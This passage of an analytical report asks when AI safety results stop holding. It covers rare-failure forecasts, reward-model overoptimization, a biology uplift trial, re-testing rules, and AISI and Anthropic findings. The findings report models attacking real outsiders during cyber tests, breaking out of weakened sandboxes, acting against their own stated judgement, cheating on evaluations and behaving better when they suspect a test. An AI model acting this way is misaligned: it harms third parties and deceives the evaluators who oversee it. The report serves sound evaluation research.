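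| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the most dangerous query | Chance of at least one harmful answer, with one answer per query |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% (measured) | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | 74% |

A developer who sampled one answer per query would almost certainly see no failures in the test, but a failure becomes more likely than not after about half a million queries. The forecast is sensitive to the slope. If −ln p fell by 25% with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, the most dangerous of 100,000 queries would have an elicitation probability of 0.6%, compared with 3.6% if −ln p fell by 40%.

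Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. However, most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02.

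The direction of the errors also matters for safety. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of concentrating on the highest. In a separate experiment on choosing which model to use to generate attacks, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, by more the further they extrapolated.

The team also forecast how often a model answering multiple-choice scenarios would choose options such as seeking power when developers gave it different standing instructions. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 points in the cases that matter most, where none of the tested instructions had made the model prefer the bad option. The simpler method's average error was 12 points overall and 18 points in those cases.

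All these forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Attackers study refusals and change their approach, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. Suppose that 1% of the million queries in the example come from attackers whose queries have an average elicitation probability of 0.1%. These attackers would get about ten harmful answers, while the original forecast implies only one or two for all million queries. The neglected variable is the source of the queries, and testing more queries from the old source would not reveal its effect.

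Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage and updating the forecast during deployment, which would at least catch gradual changes. Their experiments extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude in the number of queries. A company whose model answers billions of queries would need to extrapolate further.

### More training against a learned reward

Developers often train a model to give answers that people prefer. Human ratings are expensive, so they train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings, and then train the main model to score well with it. With enough training, the main model learns to give answers that the reward model overrates, and true quality falls while the score continues to rise.

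In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgments. They then optimized language models against the proxies and measured true quality with the gold model.

The team expressed the amount of optimization as a distance d. This is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original. The distance starts at zero and grows throughout training. If R is the gain in gold score over the original model, the fitted laws are

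R = d × (α − β × d) for best-of-n sampling

R = d × (α − β × ln d) for reinforcement learning

In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy reward model selects the one it scores highest. The constant α sets how much early optimization helps, and β sets how fast that benefit declines. Both depend on the reward model's size and the amount of data it was trained on.

True quality peaks where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n sampling this is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning it is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain equals β × d. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, constants chosen for illustration, reinforcement learning reaches its peak at d = 7.4. The last column shows the prediction of a forecaster who has measured quality only at distances 1 and 2 and fits a power law:

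| Distance d | True gain | Gain predicted by the power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | Fitted |
| 2 | 0.92 | Fitted |
| 4 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 7.4 | 1.48 | 2.08 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.51 |
| 15 | 0.88 | 3.22 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 3.86 |

At a distance of 20, the model is hardly better than before training, but the power law predicts its largest gain yet. The proxy score keeps rising, so it doesn't reveal the problem either.

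Knowing the right formula helps, but the peak is still hard to locate from early data because α/β appears in an exponent. Overestimating β by 10% moves the predicted peak from 7.4 to 5.6, and underestimating it by 10% moves the peak to 10.3. A developer needs measurements close to the peak to locate it, much as Caballero and colleagues needed points close to a break.

Best-of-n sampling is safer in this respect because the distance d grows so slowly with the number of answers. Its divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so with α = 0.8 and β = 0.16 the gain peaks at about 1,400 answers and disappears entirely only at about 200 billion. The team proposed the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Because d grows so slowly, this 60-fold extrapolation in answers is only a 1.3-fold extrapolation in d.

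True quality peaked higher with larger reward models, so the peak is a regime boundary that a better reward model can move. Larger main models gained less from optimization but overoptimized by about the same amount. Penalizing the model for moving away from the original, a common safeguard, didn't measurably improve true quality at a given distance from the original.

The gold model made these experiments affordable, but it is also their main weakness. Real people have biases that a reward model may not share, and a developer can't measure their preferences as precisely. The law's shape has still held in a different setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. The paper measured quality by GPT-4's judgments, and found that the reinforcement-learning formula had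 half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers didn't remove the decline in quality, and may have made it worse.

A safety result from early in training may therefore fail later in the same run, even if the model and method stay the same. The constants must come from the developer's own reward model, and fresh human ratings at several distances are the obvious way to detect the turn. Cheating on tests is a related sign that a model has learned to satisfy the check rather than the purpose behind it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lists on its blog a July 2026 finding of cheating in all its cybersecurity capability evaluations. This doesn't establish that overoptimization was the cause.

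### Results that newer models outgrow

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted a set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. About half could use the leading AI models of the time as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. The groups had similar backgrounds, with average scores of 4.3 and 4.6 out of 30 for previous laboratory experience.

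Four people (5.2%) in the AI group and five (6.6%) in the internet group completed the core set of tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. The team pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

This is better evidence about practical help than any written test, because the participants had to do the work themselves. It rules out a very large benefit from those models for people like these, but not a moderate one, because so few people finished. With four completions in one group and five in the other, a standard calculation gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of their completion rates, so the data are consistent with even a doubling of the rate.

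The trial's result can't be extrapolated to the models of late 2026. OpenAI's o3, a leading model when the trial began, scores 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179. The trial didn't vary model capability, so it provides no trend to extend across those 30 points. It also held users' experience with AI fixed, and people have had another year to learn how to use it.

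Completion rates can also change abruptly, as scores did on the ten-step task. If better advice raised a novice's success rate on each of five steps from 55% to 80%, the chance of completing all five would rise from 5% to 33%.

The best argument for extending the result to newer models is that novices may have failed for lack of manual skill, which written advice can't provide. If so, better models would help less than one would expect from their index scores. But the trial doesn't show that manual skill was the only obstacle, and newer models may also be better at spotting a user's mistakes. Only another trial with current models could settle this. In general, a finding that models can't help becomes outdated sooner than a finding that they can, because later models usually keep the abilities of earlier ones.

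Tests of a model's behaviour can expire for a similar reason. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, describe how AISI put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. The team recorded how often each model attempted an attack on outsiders who had nothing to do with the exercise, and what reason it gave when it held back:

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack on outsiders | Main reason for holding back |
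|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task's scope, or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task's scope, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task's scope, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task's scope, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task's scope, or harmful |

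GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it ran into obstacles, so a more capable model that can get around them could score above zero. The rates for the next two OpenAI models fit that explanation. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or out of scope, which gives more reason to expect a zero from a more capable successor. Safety tests should therefore record why a model held back as well as how often.

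AISI found that letting AI agents use more computation during a test changes their measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks they can solve, and the apparent speed of progress. A test with a tight limit on computation may therefore miss what the same model can do for a user who allows it more.

### From the test to deployment

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its score can improve without any improvement in how it behaves elsewhere. The effect is simple to write down:

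rate in the test = (1 − a) × u + a × v

Here a is the share of test runs in which the model recognizes the test, u is the model's rate of misbehaviour when it doesn't, and v is the rate when it does. A developer measures the left-hand side but needs to know u, which is a better guide to the model's behaviour in deployment.

Anthropic's sandbox tests show how much this can matter. A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts what a model can reach. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used resources from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. The rate was 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. If Mythos 5.2 never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, so that v is zero, the 3.1% is consistent with very different rates when it doesn't:

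| Runs in which the model recognizes the test | Implied rate of misbehaviour in the other runs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 43% | 5.4% |
| 92% | 39% |
| 96% | 78% |

Two of these shares come from real measurements of Mythos 5.2, though not from the sandbox tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found evaluation awareness in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic counted a transcript only if tools for reading the model's internal states linked the awareness to a choice the model made. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports AISI's finding that, in 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

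The two figures measure different things. A model can consider whether it is being tested, decide it isn't, and act as it would have anyway, so the 96% is an upper limit on how often stated suspicion could have changed the behaviour in that test. Neither figure comes with a comparison of how the model behaved with and without awareness of being tested.

#### The July incident and its replays

In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 went beyond its permitted task and acted against real people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs, with internet access on and some of the usual safeguards off. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

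Järviniemi and colleagues then replayed the most serious case with simulated outsiders, adding more and more evidence that the target was a real person unrelated to the test. When asked directly, Mythos 5 increasingly agreed that continuing would harm someone, but it kept attacking at the same rate. Even when its summary of its earlier work included an explicit instruction not to attack, the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this part of the study showed the same gap between answers and actions. A safety result from direct questions therefore can't be extended to long tasks, even for the same model and situation.

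Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish evaluation awareness, a model's belief that its safety is being tested, from simulation awareness, its belief that its surroundings are artificial. The first may make a model behave better than usual, while the second may make it behave worse because it thinks nobody real can get hurt. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its surroundings were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overestimate the rate in deployment. But Mythos 5 had also described real people as simulated during the July incident, often with poor justification. The team therefore advises evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model thought the situation was artificial.

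#### Whether the newer Claude models really improved

The fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% and 0% for later Claude models could be due to better training or more evaluation awareness. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the cause.

The size of the fall in attack rates is good evidence that behaviour improved. If Mythos 5.1 were as ready to attack as Mythos 5 whenever it didn't suspect a test, it would have had to hold back out of suspicion in 99.5% of the runs where it would otherwise have attacked. The corresponding figure for Mythos 5.2 in the sandbox tests is 92%. If awareness of being tested had changed its behaviour in only 43% of those runs, as in Anthropic's audits, Mythos 5.2's attack rate would have been about 22% instead of 3.1%. The later models also reasoned mainly about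 scope and harm when they declined to attack.

Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that they couldn't confidently attribute the fall in attacks to better alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend), because awareness of being tested rose at the same time. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment in only 2% of AISI's exercises, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. The researchers also observed that this awareness generally led models not to attack.

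Experiments suggest that awareness of being tested can make a model behave better. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes work in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning. Covert misbehaviour increased when they removed passages about being tested and decreased when they inserted such passages. The effect was clear but partial, possibly because other considerations also influence the model or because removing the words leaves some of the underlying awareness in place.

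Counting what models write may also become a less reliable way to tell whether they recognize a test. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. Such a model could presumably also recognize a test without writing that it had. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

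The newer models probably did improve, because awareness would have to be almost universal and almost perfectly effective to explain the whole fall. But the published results don't show by how much, and 3.1% is not a safe estimate of how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. The most useful missing number, which cheema asks Anthropic to publish, is the difference in behaviour between aware and unaware runs of the same test. Evaluators could also suppress the model's internal signs of awareness during a test, or compare test results with records of ordinary use.

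Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges part of the problem, listing among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes and that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly with scale. In a later system card, published with a new model, Anthropic said that the incidents in cybersecurity tests had increased its uncertainty.

### Rules for when a result expires

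Every safety result has a limited domain, so someone has to decide when to test again. A result can be out of date before it is published. On 9 November 2026, METR (2026) published observations on Mythos 5.2 that dated from 23 September. It referred readers who wanted its broader view to a newer assessment that had come out four days earlier and drew on much more internal information.

Companies at first tied renewed testing mainly to effective compute. The later rules rely more on changes in the model, changes in its use, or time:

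| Rule | When to test or report again |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Effective compute more than doubles, or a major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Effective compute grows sixfold, or after three months of progress in fine-tuning |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Effective compute grows fourfold, or after six months of progress in fine-tuning and similar methods |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new frontier model, an unexpectedly large gain from an update, or a change in use that makes the old report inapplicable |
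| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | The case for accepting the risk weakens materially; normally at least every six months for a company's most capable models |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | A new risk report every three to six months |

If effective compute grew 16-fold a year, as in the earlier example of a steady trend, it would reach the limits in the first three rules after about three, eight and six months. Google DeepMind's three-month limit for fine-tuning could therefore trigger new tests well before its compute limit did. Compute limits work only if compute is a good guide to risk. A developer can measure its training compute exactly, but has to estimate the gains from better methods. Those gains can also differ between skills, so the same increase in effective compute might improve a model's writing slightly and its cybersecurity skills a great deal.

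Testing at fixed intervals catches changes from any cause, including ones nobody thought to list, but a sudden change may come just after a test. Google DeepMind's later frameworks address this with early-warning tests, whose alert level is low enough to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level of capability before the next round of testing. Setting that level requires extrapolating how much models could improve between rounds, so faster progress requires a lower alert level.

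#### Anthropic's threshold for a doubled pace

Anthropic also has a threshold for the pace of progress, which applies when AI speeds up AI development enough to fit two years of progress into one. The *Risk Report* from August includes an update to the company's threshold for automated AI research, so a forecaster should check the wording in force at the time. The highest self-improvement threshold in OpenAI's 2025 framework is much further away. It requires a generation of progress in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

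A doubled pace is a sensible trigger because every other safety result stays valid for less time when progress is faster. If a six-month interval was right at the old pace, three months would be right at the new one. But the threshold is hard to apply. METR's estimate for Anthropic is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an uncertainty range that extends above and below two, and METR attributes only part of the acceleration to AI.

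A company would also notice the change late. If an index had been rising by 14 points a year, a doubling of the pace would add only 3.5 extra points in the first three months, and neighbouring models often differ by that much. A company that waited for statistical certainty could work at double speed for half a year or more before acknowledging that it had crossed the threshold.

#### Safety margins in the EU's Code of Practice

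The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act, deals with this uncertainty through safety margins. Signatories define levels of risk and decide in advance which are acceptable. They must leave a margin for capabilities that improve after the assessment, for tests that miss some of what a model can do, and for safeguards that people get around. The Code also lists the past accuracy of similar assessments as a consideration. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level their existing models have reached, and state their assumptions.

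A forecaster can work out the size of the margin, which the Code doesn't set. Suppose a developer considers the risk unacceptable once a model can complete 100-hour tasks, and will reassess the risk in six months. If the test may understate the model's time horizon by a factor of two, and better tools may double the horizon before the review, the developer should act when the measured horizon reaches 25 hours. If the assessment also has to cover the developer's next models, the margin must allow for the wider trend. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow 3.2-fold in six months. Combined with the twofold measurement error, this lowers the threshold for action to about 16 hours.

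The factors of two in this example are assumptions, and a developer should replace them with figures from its own record. If past tests missed abilities that users later found, the size of those misses is the best available estimate of the next one. Evaluation awareness is harder to cover with a wider margin because the size of the error isn't even roughly known. The sandbox result of 3.1% could correspond to anything from 3% to 78% outside the test, so the developer needs a different test.
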